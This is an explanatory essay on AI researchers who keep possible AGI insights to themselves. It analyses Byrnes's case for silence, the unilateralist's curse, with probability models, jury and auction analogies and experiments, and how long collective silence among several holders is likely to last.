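# The unilateralist's curse and collective silence about ideas that could lead to AGI

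## Researchers who keep ideas about AGI to themselves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers believe that today's leading AI systems will never reach AGI and that they themselves know part of what those systems lack. They keep quiet because they think telling anyone would be dangerous. But several people may have had the same idea independently, and any one of them can make it public. Probability theory, the history of nuclear physics and recent AI research have some bearing on how long such a silence can last and whether it is wise.

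In 2025, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, described keeping an idea about AGI to themselves. The commenter evaluates AI systems for a living and on some days sends them 250,000 requests. A year earlier, they had guessed that existing systems were four or five breakthroughs away from AGI, most of them unknown. One had since arrived, models that work through a problem in steps before answering, and the commenter now thought that one more might close half the remaining distance. They claimed to know where to look for it but would not say what the idea was. They said they could sketch a research plan and would have spent about $20,000 of their own money on renting chips to try it if they had wanted AGI. They had also written down specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe to hold themselves accountable.

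They kept their ideas to themselves because they expected AGI to lead almost inevitably to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that reasons much better and faster than people in essentially every domain, and then to a loss of human control. They wanted to sound credible enough to make a few clever people hesitate, without being so specific that a reader would want to join in. Other users objected that several large AI companies were already working on the same thing, so one person's silence would change nothing. One reply was that a couple of companies having AGI privately is very different from anybody being able to build it on top of a freely downloadable model.

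The systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks first trained to predict text and then refined with further training. An LLM sceptic thinks that LLMs will not reach AGI without a different kind of algorithm. An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The relevant kind here is a hazardous insight, an idea that would bring AGI closer if it became known and that its holder thinks harmful to spread for that reason. A holder is any person or group that has the insight, whether or not others know it. Disclosure is any act that makes the insight available to people who would use it, such as publishing a paper or discussing it at a conference.

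### Byrnes's appeal

Steven Byrnes has argued for silence under his own name. He trained as a physicist, has worked on AI safety since 2021, and is now at the Astera Institute, where he studies the risks of "brain-like AGI", AI that would learn the way the human brain does. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) called himself an LLM sceptic (in his words, a "plateau-ist") but declined to argue for the view, partly because the argument would touch on infohazards. In June 2026 he added a note that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines still improve with every release but will never take over the world, and his claim is that LLMs may likewise keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others that matter a great deal.

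If that is right, AGI depends on new algorithms, and larger training runs are irrelevant for now. Byrnes guessed that scaling and algorithmic research compete for the same effort, so the pause on giant AI experiments that others were then campaigning for would speed up the research he feared more. He asked researchers not to release insights and tools relevant to AGI on arXiv (where scientists post papers, often ahead of peer review), on GitHub (where programmers share code) or at the large machine-learning conferences. He also wanted managers to stop basing salaries, hiring and promotion on open publication. He noted that researchers in almost every other private industry publish far less than those in AI, and gave the rocket company SpaceX as an example.

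He keeps his ideas about what powerful AI requires to himself, and argues that he should do so whether or not they are right. If they are wrong, it is just as well that he doesn't spread them. If they are right, spreading them could bring AGI somewhat sooner, which he thinks would be bad.

Let *p* be the holder's probability that the idea is right, *m* the number of months by which disclosure would then bring AGI forward, and *h* the harm done by each of those months. The expected harm of disclosure is *p* × *m* × *h*. Doubt about the idea makes this product smaller but never negative, so a holder who is quite unsure of an idea can still have reason to withhold it. Any good that disclosure would do need not shrink along with *p*, because even a wrong idea has some value in the open, where other people can refute it. Somebody who gives their idea a 5% chance of being right, and who sees a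 solid benefit in having it discussed, might therefore reasonably publish. Byrnes grants that disclosure has benefits, and that in particular cases the help to safety research outweighs the harm, but he thinks that for his own ideas the harms are mostly greater. The either-way argument is therefore a judgement about harms and benefits with one branch set to roughly zero, and it is weaker than it first looks. It also depends heavily on *m*, which will be close to zero if somebody else is about to publish the same idea.

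Two years later Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, explained why he thinks the algorithm matters so much. He expects a new kind of AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to run an AGI at human level and human speed, and also to train it from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation that developers were spending on LLMs in 2022. Once people know how such a system works, he thinks tens of thousands of them around the world would be able to train a superintelligence. Government monitoring of giant data centres would then help only a little. He thinks the bottleneck on the path to AGI is small experiments with toy models, but he considers rules against these too unlikely to be worth discussing. The only way he sees to slow the transition deliberately requires excellent secrecy about the algorithms and a single group far in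 the lead, and he thinks even that would stretch it out by months rather than years.

These numbers are guesses, as Byrnes says, and his estimate of computing power rests largely on his opinions about what computations the brain performs. But someone who accepts them has reason to care about a single paper. If AGI needs only a gaming chip, a leaked idea could give almost anyone nearly all they lack to build it, whereas if AGI needs a hundred-billion-dollar data centre, the idea helps only a handful of companies.

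Byrnes wrote in the 2023 post that asking researchers nicely to change their culture would not buy much time, "but maybe a bit", and that he had no better ideas. A commenter who was also an LLM sceptic, and who also preferred not to go into detail, was gloomier and feared that various people already know most of what is needed for AGI. This could mean that several people each have the whole idea, in which case any one person's silence protects very little. It could also mean that different people hold different pieces, in which case each disclosure gives away only a part and the danger is that somebody puts the parts together.

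### What the case for silence assumes

Byrnes and the anonymous commenters differ on the details, but the kind of collective silence they have in mind makes sense only if something like the following is true.

1. Something is missing. LLMs will not reach AGI through more data, more chips and more training of the present kinds.
2. The missing thing is compact. One person can hold it, and can pass it on in a paper, a code release or a conversation.
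3. It is worse for AGI to come earlier than to come later.
4. More than one person holds the insight, or soon will.

A researcher who is the only one to have an idea can keep it secret by staying quiet. If several researchers have it, secrecy depends on what all of them decide, though this gives them no additional reason to stay quiet.

### Is anything missing?

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether LLMs will lead to AGI, and the evidence has changed a good deal. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Scepticism is more respectable in the wider AI field. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence ("For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence", Alliancy, September 2026).

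The speed of progress over the last few years counts against the sceptics. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (METR, May 2026) gave at least sixteen hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest time horizon that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

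Some sceptical forecasts look poor against those numbers. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, urged readers to rethink their focus on doom if little had changed by that year. One commenter replied that "something is missing" from LLMs and expected them to stall before 2028, if they had not already. The commenter had concrete guesses about the missing piece but did not share them, and thought it would multiply existing training and running costs by less than ten. They put the chance of uncontrolled superintelligence within ten years at more than 80% once somebody published the missing piece convincingly. LLMs had not stalled by the autumn of 2026, though they still could before 2028.

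Byrnes's scepticism is harder to weaken with evidence of progress. His 2023 post separates people who doubt LLMs on empirical grounds, because present systems don't impress them and they expect data or computing power to run out, from people who doubt them on theoretical grounds, because they think LLMs are built wrongly for the job. Rapid gains weaken the first group's case far more than the second's. In February 2026 Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Byrnes that LLM systems could now manage tasks of perhaps fourteen hours, and asked whether they had progressed faster than he had thought possible. Byrnes said that he had never had a strong view either way, but would have guessed lower if forced to guess beforehand. He still held that LLMs draw most of their power from imitating what people have written, and that they struggle more the further a task is from their training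 data. There is so much training data that a great deal of useful work, including ordinary programming, is close to it.

He also doesn't think that more of the newer kinds of training will help. *Foom & Doom 1* explicitly includes among these reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, the method behind much of the recent progress. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. The test is demanding, so outsiders have few chances to prove him wrong before an AI passes it, especially since he keeps some of his reasons private.

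Mathematics offers a clearer test, since a proof either works or fails. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a running series of LessWrong notes, Ruthenis argued in a discussion from before the latest results that AI systems had so far solved problems by combining known pieces in predictable ways. He saw nothing like "move 37", which startled expert Go players in a 2016 match and helped the program AlphaGo to win. He found it tempting in principle to reply that the same methods will produce conceptual novelty given enough computing power. The strength of that reply depends on how much computing power is enough, since a program that generates proofs at random would also succeed in principle if it ran for long enough.

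Results since then challenge this answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check ("Sharing AI progress in mathematics", OpenAI, October 2026). They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. OpenAI warns that the results without a computer-checked version could contain errors, according to "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (The Next Web, October 2026). Mathematicians have had almost no time to judge whether any of the work rests on a new concept in Ruthenis's sense. If some of it does, his objection loses most of its force. Byrnes's objection would still stand, because founding a company is not much like proving a theorem.

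A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain's cortex seems to do roughly the same type of thing as an LLM, but that LLMs lack any counterpart to the regions beneath it. On this view, which falls between the two camps, AGI would look like an LLM with some extra parts attached, and LLMs could improve quickly while still missing those parts. Disclosing a missing part would then become more dangerous as LLMs improve, because anyone who learned of it could attach it to a stronger system.

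LLMs might also find the missing idea themselves. One reader of Byrnes's 2023 post expected automated systems to stumble on the necessary changes by trying millions of ideas drawn from published code and papers. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools, comparable to a good software library. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This seems to fit Byrnes's view better than the Anthropic figure does, but it covers only two cases.

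None of this settles whether something is missing, but a person with an idea may not need that settled. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that LLMs will suffice has a lower *p* than Byrnes, but if *h* is as large as these people believe, the product *p* × *m* × *h* can still be large.

### One idea, or a thousand small ones

Even if LLMs do fall short, a single person might not be able to give away what they lack. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six gaps, including continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends), planning at several levels of detail, and data efficiency. Its writer is as sceptical about LLMs as Byrnes, but nobody would call the list hazardous, because it names problems without offering solutions. Byrnes also says publicly that human brains depend on reinforcement learning far more than LLMs do. The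 ideas he withholds would have to be more specific than that to do any harm.

Byrnes expects a compact answer because of what is known about the brain. Its design has to fit into the human genome, which is rather small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of that one design invented farming, science and rockets. So Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found. Once a new kind of AI first does something impressive, he expects the remaining work to reach superintelligence to take between zero and thirty person-years. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a detailed forecast scenario published in 2025, in which the equivalent work takes millions of person-years.

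One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such a thing already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare and offers a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Another objection, raised under his 2023 post, is that AGI might come about through many modest improvements. Deep learning, the technology behind LLMs, advanced this way as researchers changed how they set up, trained and arranged their networks. If AGI does too, hardly any single idea is worth hiding. In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes answered that the long run of improvements to LLMs reflects their dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AGI would not share. His answer is coherent, but the only working example of a compact design is the brain, which neuroscientists have so far failed to understand.

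### Whether later is better

Byrnes wants AGI later because he thinks the world is unprepared and is making slow, steady progress on getting ready. He told Liron, with some reluctance, that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%. His argument depends on the progress as much as the danger, because delay helps little if nobody uses it to prepare. One reader of the 2023 post doubted that much of the safety community's work had clear value, and noted that safety researchers often drift into making AI more capable. Byrnes replied that he saw useful new concepts appear every year, including his own, but admitted that this might not convince a sceptic.

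Byrnes says that many AI researchers think it would be better for AGI to arrive sooner. If one of them has the same idea as he does, they have every reason to publish it, and doing so overrides his decision to keep it to himself. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning people ends up deciding for all of them.

### How many people know

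It is easy to find people who say they are withholding ideas. Byrnes is one, and the commenter with the stored predictions is another. Two people replied to Byrnes's 2023 post with deliberately partial accounts of what LLMs lack, and one of them said further details were probably best kept out of public discussion. In 2026 another LessWrong user who keeps their suspicions private used the made-up words "flobination" and "grinkling" for the missing ingredients. Some of these people may be the same person, and they may all be wrong.

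These researchers may also have quite different ideas in mind. The history of algorithms is no clear guide to how often people arrive at the same idea. Byrnes gave two examples in the discussion under the post. The fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies, took its modern form in 1965, but others had the gist of it in 1942 and 1932, and Gauss had the basic idea in 1805. People rediscovered it several times without hearing of it from anyone else. Judea Pearl introduced belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities at once, in 1982. Byrnes could see no reason why nobody had published it twenty years earlier, since the computers of the 1960s could have run it, but another reader thought it had arrived at about the normal time. A researcher can't tell from these examples whether their own idea is one that others will keep rediscovering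 or one that they could miss for decades, and asking around would itself be a form of disclosure.

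## The unilateralist's curse, step by step

When several well-meaning people have the same insight and each judges alone whether disclosing it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave this problem its name and a simple model. A revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), appeared in a journal. It begins with an imaginary group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The paper also gives a real example. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth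 century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, expecting that a few rabbits would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### The model

N people can each disclose the same idea. The true value of disclosure to the world is V*, which is positive if disclosure does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate of it, equal to V* plus an independent random error. Each person discloses if their estimate is above zero.

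Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If disclosure is harmful, a person stays silent as long as their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, and the probability of that is F(−V*). All N people stay silent with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them discloses is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If V* = −1, disclosure is harmful by one standard deviation of people's errors. F(1) is about 0.841, so one person acting alone discloses by mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the probability that at least one discloses is 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues round to "passing 50%". With five it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The probability approaches 100%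 as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it.

Nobody in this example is reckless or selfish. Each person judges correctly 84% of the time and is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. The bias towards disclosure arises only in the group, because the group does whatever its most hopeful member thinks best. Individual over-optimism would be a separate problem that raises the risk further.

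Although a group of this kind often makes bad disclosures, it almost never misses a good one. If disclosure is good, with V* = +1, a single person wrongly keeps quiet 16% of the time, but five people all keep quiet only about once in ten thousand times.

The strength of the curse depends on how large the harm is relative to people's errors in estimating it. At V* = −2, a group of ten discloses 21% of the time, and at V* = −3 it does so about 1% of the time. The curse is strong when the typical error is at least as large as the value being estimated, which is probably the case for an AGI insight. People like Byrnes think the harm would be enormous, but informed people disagree about whether earlier AGI would be a catastrophe or a blessing, so the errors are probably enormous too.

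### Auctions and juries

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of the same thing, such as the oil under a piece of seabed, the bidder with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is usually too high. With ten bidders and standard normal errors, it exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Bidders who offer their full estimate therefore tend to regret winning, which is called the winner's curse. Sensible bidders work out what the thing is likely to be worth if everyone else valued it less, and bid that lower amount, which economists call bid shading.

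People often shade too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which buyers made offers to sellers who knew more than they did. In a set-up prone to the winner's curse, the average bid was 3.78, while a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3. In a second set-up, where the same lapse in reasoning leads to bids that are too low, the average bid was 0.74 and the rational bid was about 1. In a third, where the lapse makes no difference, the average was 2.03 and the rational bid was about 2. Since the buyers erred in both directions, they seem to have overlooked what they could infer about the value from the sellers' behaviour, rather than to have been generally rash.

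The unilateralist's curse has a well-known opposite. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each person is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. With the five people from before and V* = −1, a harmful disclosure happens 58% of the time if any one of them can disclose, but about 3% of the time if the same five people, with the same estimates, must first approve it by majority vote. The vote depends on the group's middle estimate, which tends to become more accurate as the group grows, while unilateral disclosure depends on the highest estimate, which tends to become more extreme.

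### What the others' silence implies

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which each person becomes less ready to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. People can follow it in several ways, including voting and deferring to others. One way, equivalent to bid shading, needs no communication. A holder asks whether disclosure would still look good assuming everyone else has considered it and declined.

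This is worth assuming because the holder's choice matters only if it is true. If someone else will disclose the insight, it gets out whatever this holder does, so those cases can't count for or against disclosure. The anonymous LessWrong commenter met the objection that one person's silence changes nothing when others are working on the same idea. In the model, that is a reason for indifference, not for publishing. The holder's choice matters when nobody else publishes, and then the others' silence is evidence that the holder has misjudged.

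To quantify this, Bostrom and colleagues assume that V* itself has a standard normal distribution, and that people believe this before they see any evidence. Disclosure is then as likely to be good as bad. A person whose evidence points to a value of 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27, halfway between the evidence and the starting point of zero, because the two are equally uncertain. This adjustment doesn't remove the curse, because half of a positive number is still positive.

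Now suppose there are two people, and each discloses only if their evidence points to a value above some threshold T. The best T is the one at which a person whose evidence points to exactly T is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, given that the other has declined:

E[V* | own evidence = T, other's evidence < T] = 0

The E stands for the expected value. If it were above zero at the threshold, the two would be passing up disclosures that are worth making, and if it were below zero they would be making some that they should not. For normal distributions the condition simplifies to

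T × Φ(T/√6) = √(2/3) × φ(T/√6)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and φ is the height of the bell curve there. At T = 0.54 the left side is 0.54 × 0.587, or 0.317, and the right side is 0.816 × 0.389, or 0.318, so the two sides match to within rounding. In plain terms, evidence of 0.54 justifies an expectation of 0.27, and learning that the other person declined lowers the expectation by another 0.27, which leaves nothing.

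With four people, the same reasoning applies to the silence of three others, which is stronger evidence, so the best threshold rises to about 1. If V* = −1, a group of four that uses this threshold discloses 9% of the time, compared with 50% for a group whose members trust their own estimates. If V* = +1, the group using the threshold still discloses 94% of the time. The good disclosures that the threshold prevents are mostly those that are only mildly good. At V* = +0.5, the group using it discloses 77% of the time, compared with 99% for the other group.

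### Rational people, and people in experiments

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, emphasizes this correction and argues that the curse afflicts only people who fail to think about when their choice matters. The post adapts a 1998 analysis of juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, in which each person gets a yes or no about whether publication would be good. Suppose there are 15 people and each answer is right 75% of the time. If everybody who gets a yes publishes, silence from the other 14 means that they all got a no. One yes against 14 noes leaves a chance of less than one in a million that publication is good, so a rational person with a yes should stay silent. But if everybody reasons this way and stays silent whatever their answer, the silence of the others carries no information, and the person with a yes should publish after all.

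People can escape the circle by randomising, so that each person who gets a yes publishes with a probability of about 15%. Where people have finer evidence than a yes or no, they can use a threshold instead. Under the randomised rule, the 15 publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time and fail to publish a good one about 18% of the time. Adding more people hardly changes these figures. If everyone who got a yes simply published, the 15 would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. Rationality therefore stops disclosure from becoming almost certain as the group grows, but the result is still rather poor, as the post notes. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

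Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, had already worked out the general theory in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012). He considers people who have the same preferences, are equally likely to come across any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. Since nothing distinguishes them, they will all settle on the same strategy. Armstrong proves that the best strategy they could all share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single person can improve matters by departing from it. By symmetry, if one of N people makes a small change in strategy, it does 1/N of the good or harm that would follow if everyone made the same change, so if no joint change helps, no individual change helps either.

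When the shared strategy involves chance, any one person can change their own probabilities without making the expected outcome worse, as long as the others keep to theirs. The 15 potential authors, for instance, do best if each publishes 15% of the time after a yes, but any one of them could publish every time without worsening the expected outcome. If several of them did so, the curse would return. Wanting to do good is therefore not enough to keep each person to the shared strategy.

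Armstrong also notes that the group might do better still if its members could take different roles. The 15 authors' randomised strategy is wrong about 30% of the time if good and bad papers are equally common. If they had agreed beforehand on one person to decide while the rest stayed silent, they would be wrong 25% of the time, despite using only one of their 15 pieces of evidence. People who don't know of each other can't make such an agreement.

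*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on whether people make anything like the right correction, including scenario studies with policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and games for money with members of the public. People often imposed an outcome on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad result sometimes held them back, but usually not enough, so they acted alone too often. It held them back more when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, which may well describe the holders of an AGI insight.

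In one of the games, a prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless somebody chooses B. Each player gets a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and decides how reliable a hint must be before they will act on it by choosing B. *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation by Baldava, fits simple formulas to the thresholds that Lewis and colleagues reported. According to these formulas, players in groups of three require a reliability of about 76% on average, close to the ideal of about 75%. In groups of 40, they still require only about 77%, although the ideal is about 96%. The formulas are approximations, but if they are roughly right, people are sensibly cautious in very small groups and become barely more cautious as the group grows. Players' thresholds also vary a lot, so a large group is likely to contain someone with an unusually low threshold as well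 as someone with a misleading hint.

Evidence from business is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that firms bidding in federal auctions dealt with the winner's curse impressively well. But those firms had money at stake and professionals to work out their bids, while a researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous idea has probably never faced that decision before.

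### When one person can block

The model also works in reverse when a project needs everybody's agreement, because the most pessimistic person then decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues take an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he has to stay. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although many vetoes reflect national interest more than a different view of the common good.

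The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, with the signs reversed. If five people can each veto something with a true value of +1, at least one will do so 58% of the time. The correction also reverses, so when two people each have a veto, neither should use it unless their evidence points to a value below −0.54, because the other person's support would be a reason to think the project is better than it looks.

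Both forms can occur in research on AGI. If a safety researcher asks five colleagues to clear a paper, and each can stop it, the group will suppress too many good papers. If five researchers hold the same insight and each can publish it, the group will release too many bad ones. Which error the group makes depends on whether one person can release the insight or block its release. We could also describe the second group as people who can each break a joint silence, but the result would be the same, because the person most in favor of disclosure is also the person least in favor of silence.

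### Where the curse matters in practice

Four years after his technical report, Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, wrote that the argument was easy to follow and "has the advantage of being true", but he questioned how often it matters. In his view, society already has many institutions that stop a lone optimist from doing much damage, even if nobody designed them with the curse in mind. His example is a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule with signs of side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though many others are running similar searches, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers. Similarly, most people are right to think that a given new company will fail, but a market economy benefits from founders who try anyway.

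Armstrong thought that the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation and new technologies, and he noted that future AI belongs to all three. This seems right, particularly for a hazardous insight. The malaria researcher can safely be optimistic because other people will check the molecule before any patient takes it. A researcher who posts an algorithm online makes it directly available to everyone who might use it, and it can't be recalled at a later stage.

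### Where an AGI insight strains the model

The figures above depend on assumptions that Bostrom and colleagues chose for simplicity, and they acknowledge several complications. The most doubtful assumption, when applied to LLM sceptics, is that their errors are independent. Many of them read the same forums, and some have taken their views about AGI from the same few writers. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) mentions common sources of information as one reason votes can be correlated, and points out that adding voters then achieves little because they will vote the same way.

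Suppose that ten people hold an insight with V* = −1, but six of them have adopted the estimate of a seventh, an admired writer. The group now has only four separate estimates, and the probability of disclosure falls from 82% to 50%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) starts from opinion leaders like this writer and translates their influence into the usual statistical measures of correlation.

Influence is usually less complete than that. Suppose instead that everybody's error is part shared and part personal, in equal measure, so that the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5. The probability that at least one person makes a harmful disclosure at V* = −1 then grows more slowly with the size of the group:

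| Number of holders | Independent errors | Half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |

If the errors were wholly shared, the figure would be 16% for a group of any size. Nobody would need to raise their threshold, since the others would have the same evidence and their reactions would reveal nothing new. But when the shared error was a bad one, they would all make it, and consulting the others would not help.

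Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this kind of dependence in AI systems in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had ten language-model judges pick the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. They use the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, to calculate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among three leading models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56. These three were more accurate than the others, but they made largely the same mistakes as one another.

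The figure of 3.5 shouldn't be put straight into the formula for the curse, because Hossain and colleagues' formula describes how precise an average is, while the curse depends on the most extreme estimate. In the half-shared column of the table, their formula would count ten people as only 1.8 independent people, but the 54% chance of disclosure is what we would expect from between four and five. In this example, correlation reduces the benefit of averaging faster than it reduces the curse. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) likewise reports that a single number can't capture the effect of correlation on voting without further assumptions. The curse among LLM sceptics is therefore weaker than a count of heads would suggest, but not negligible.

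The correction also requires a holder to know N or have a reasonable guess. Bostrom and colleagues say that the calculation can include uncertainty about the number, but that this makes the model much more complex. Guessing too low or too high can lead to worse decisions. If four people have the insight and each believes they are alone, they will see no reason for extra caution, and a disclosure with V* = −1 will happen 50% of the time instead of 9%. If a person is alone but uses the threshold for four, they will make a disclosure with V* = +1 only 50% of the time instead of 84%. A holder can't tell which case they are in from the absence of any publication, since several people may have considered the insight and declined to publish it, or nobody else may have thought of it.

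The model also assumes that everyone has the same aims. A comment on another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, observes that the case against acting alone mostly relies on this assumption. In the model, people who disagree about disclosure have made different errors about a single true value. Some of the people who might find a missing piece of AGI would disagree for other reasons. They may want the money or the credit, or they may care less than Byrnes does about what could go wrong. Reflecting on other people's silence won't restrain someone who isn't aiming at the common good. Even when aims are shared, the correction works less well if one person doesn't use it. If three out of four people use the threshold of 1 and the fourth trusts their own estimate, the chance of a disclosure with V* = −1 rises from 9% to 21%. If the fourth is determined to publish, the caution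 of the other three achieves nothing.

Finally, people in the model decide only once, and they disclose either everything or nothing. In practice, someone with a real insight can disclose part of it, as some of the sceptics under Byrnes's post did. Someone who keeps quiet today can also change their mind next year, after a new job, a quarrel or a run of impressive results from somebody else's system. Their later estimates will resemble the earlier ones, so the decisions aren't independent, but each time they reconsider, they might decide to disclose.

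## How long silence lasts among many holders, and when it unravels

Even if each holder of an insight is very unlikely to disclose it in a given year, the risk that someone will adds up over people and years.

### A small chance every year

A simple model gives a sense of how fast the risk grows. It is only an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study. Suppose that N people hold an insight and that each discloses at a rate λ, which is roughly the chance that a given holder discloses within a year. λ covers every way of letting the idea out, from a planned paper to a careless remark at a conference. If λ stays constant and the holders act independently, the group discloses at a rate of Nλ, and the chance that silence survives for t years is

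S(t) = e^(−Nλt)

If N people each independently disclose an idea at a rate of λ per year, silence lasts 1/(Nλ) years on average. With a λ of 2%, one person would stay silent for an average of 50 years, but ten people would stay silent for only five. The ten have a 37% chance of staying silent for five years and a 14% chance of staying silent for ten.

Because the individual rates add up, the least reliable holder matters far more than the most reliable one. If one of the ten never breaks silence, the group's average silence rises from five years to 5.6. If one instead has a rate of 50%, and so would stay silent for two years on average, the group's average falls to 1.5 years.

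| Holders | Average length of silence | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 2% | 5.0 years | 37% |
| Nine at 2%, one perfectly silent | 5.6 years | 41% |
| Nine at 2%, one at 50% | 1.5 years | 3% |
| Ten at 1% | 10 years | 61% |
| Ten at 2%, with four more joining each year | 2.7 years | 14% |

The last row allows for new holders, who may rediscover the idea or hear it from a friend who trusts them. If four join each year, the group reaches 30 after five years. This growth lowers the chance that silence lasts five years from 37% to 14%, and the chance that it lasts ten years from 14% to about 0.25%. Four a year is a guess, because some ideas are rediscovered much faster than others.

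Long silences require very low disclosure rates. For ten holders to have a 90% chance of all staying silent for ten years, each would need a λ of about 0.1% a year, or an average of one disclosure per thousand years.

Assuming that holders act independently probably underestimates how long silence lasts. They may all be waiting for the same kind of event, such as a startling result from a rival method that convinces them silence no longer protects anything. Suppose half of each holder's 2% annual chance of disclosing comes from an event that would make all ten disclose together, and half from private causes. The group's rate is then 1% for the shared event plus ten times 1% for the private causes, or 11% a year, and silence lasts nine years on average instead of five. Shared errors weaken the one-shot curse in a similar way.

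In principle, a holder can also learn something from how long silence has lasted. Suppose a holder thinks it equally likely that nobody else has the idea and that nine others do, each with a λ of 2%. The nine would have a 41% chance of all staying silent for five years. If nothing has appeared by then, the holder should raise the probability of being alone from 50% to 71%. That is a modest shift for five years of waiting, and calculating it requires a guess at λ.

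### Replaceability

Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would soon have disclosed the insight anyway, has an exact value in the model. If a holder who would otherwise never disclose does so today, they end a silence that the remaining N − 1 people would have ended after an average of

D = 1/((N − 1)λ)

years. With a λ of 2%, D is 50 years if there are two holders, 5.6 years if there are ten and about one year if there are fifty. If ten holders gain four more every year, D falls from 5.6 years to 2.8.

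D also limits how far a disclosure can bring AGI forward. If the first of nine other holders would have released the idea in 5.6 years on average, publishing it today can't be expected to bring AGI forward by much more than that. The effect will be smaller if something else is also delaying AGI, such as a second idea that nobody has found yet.

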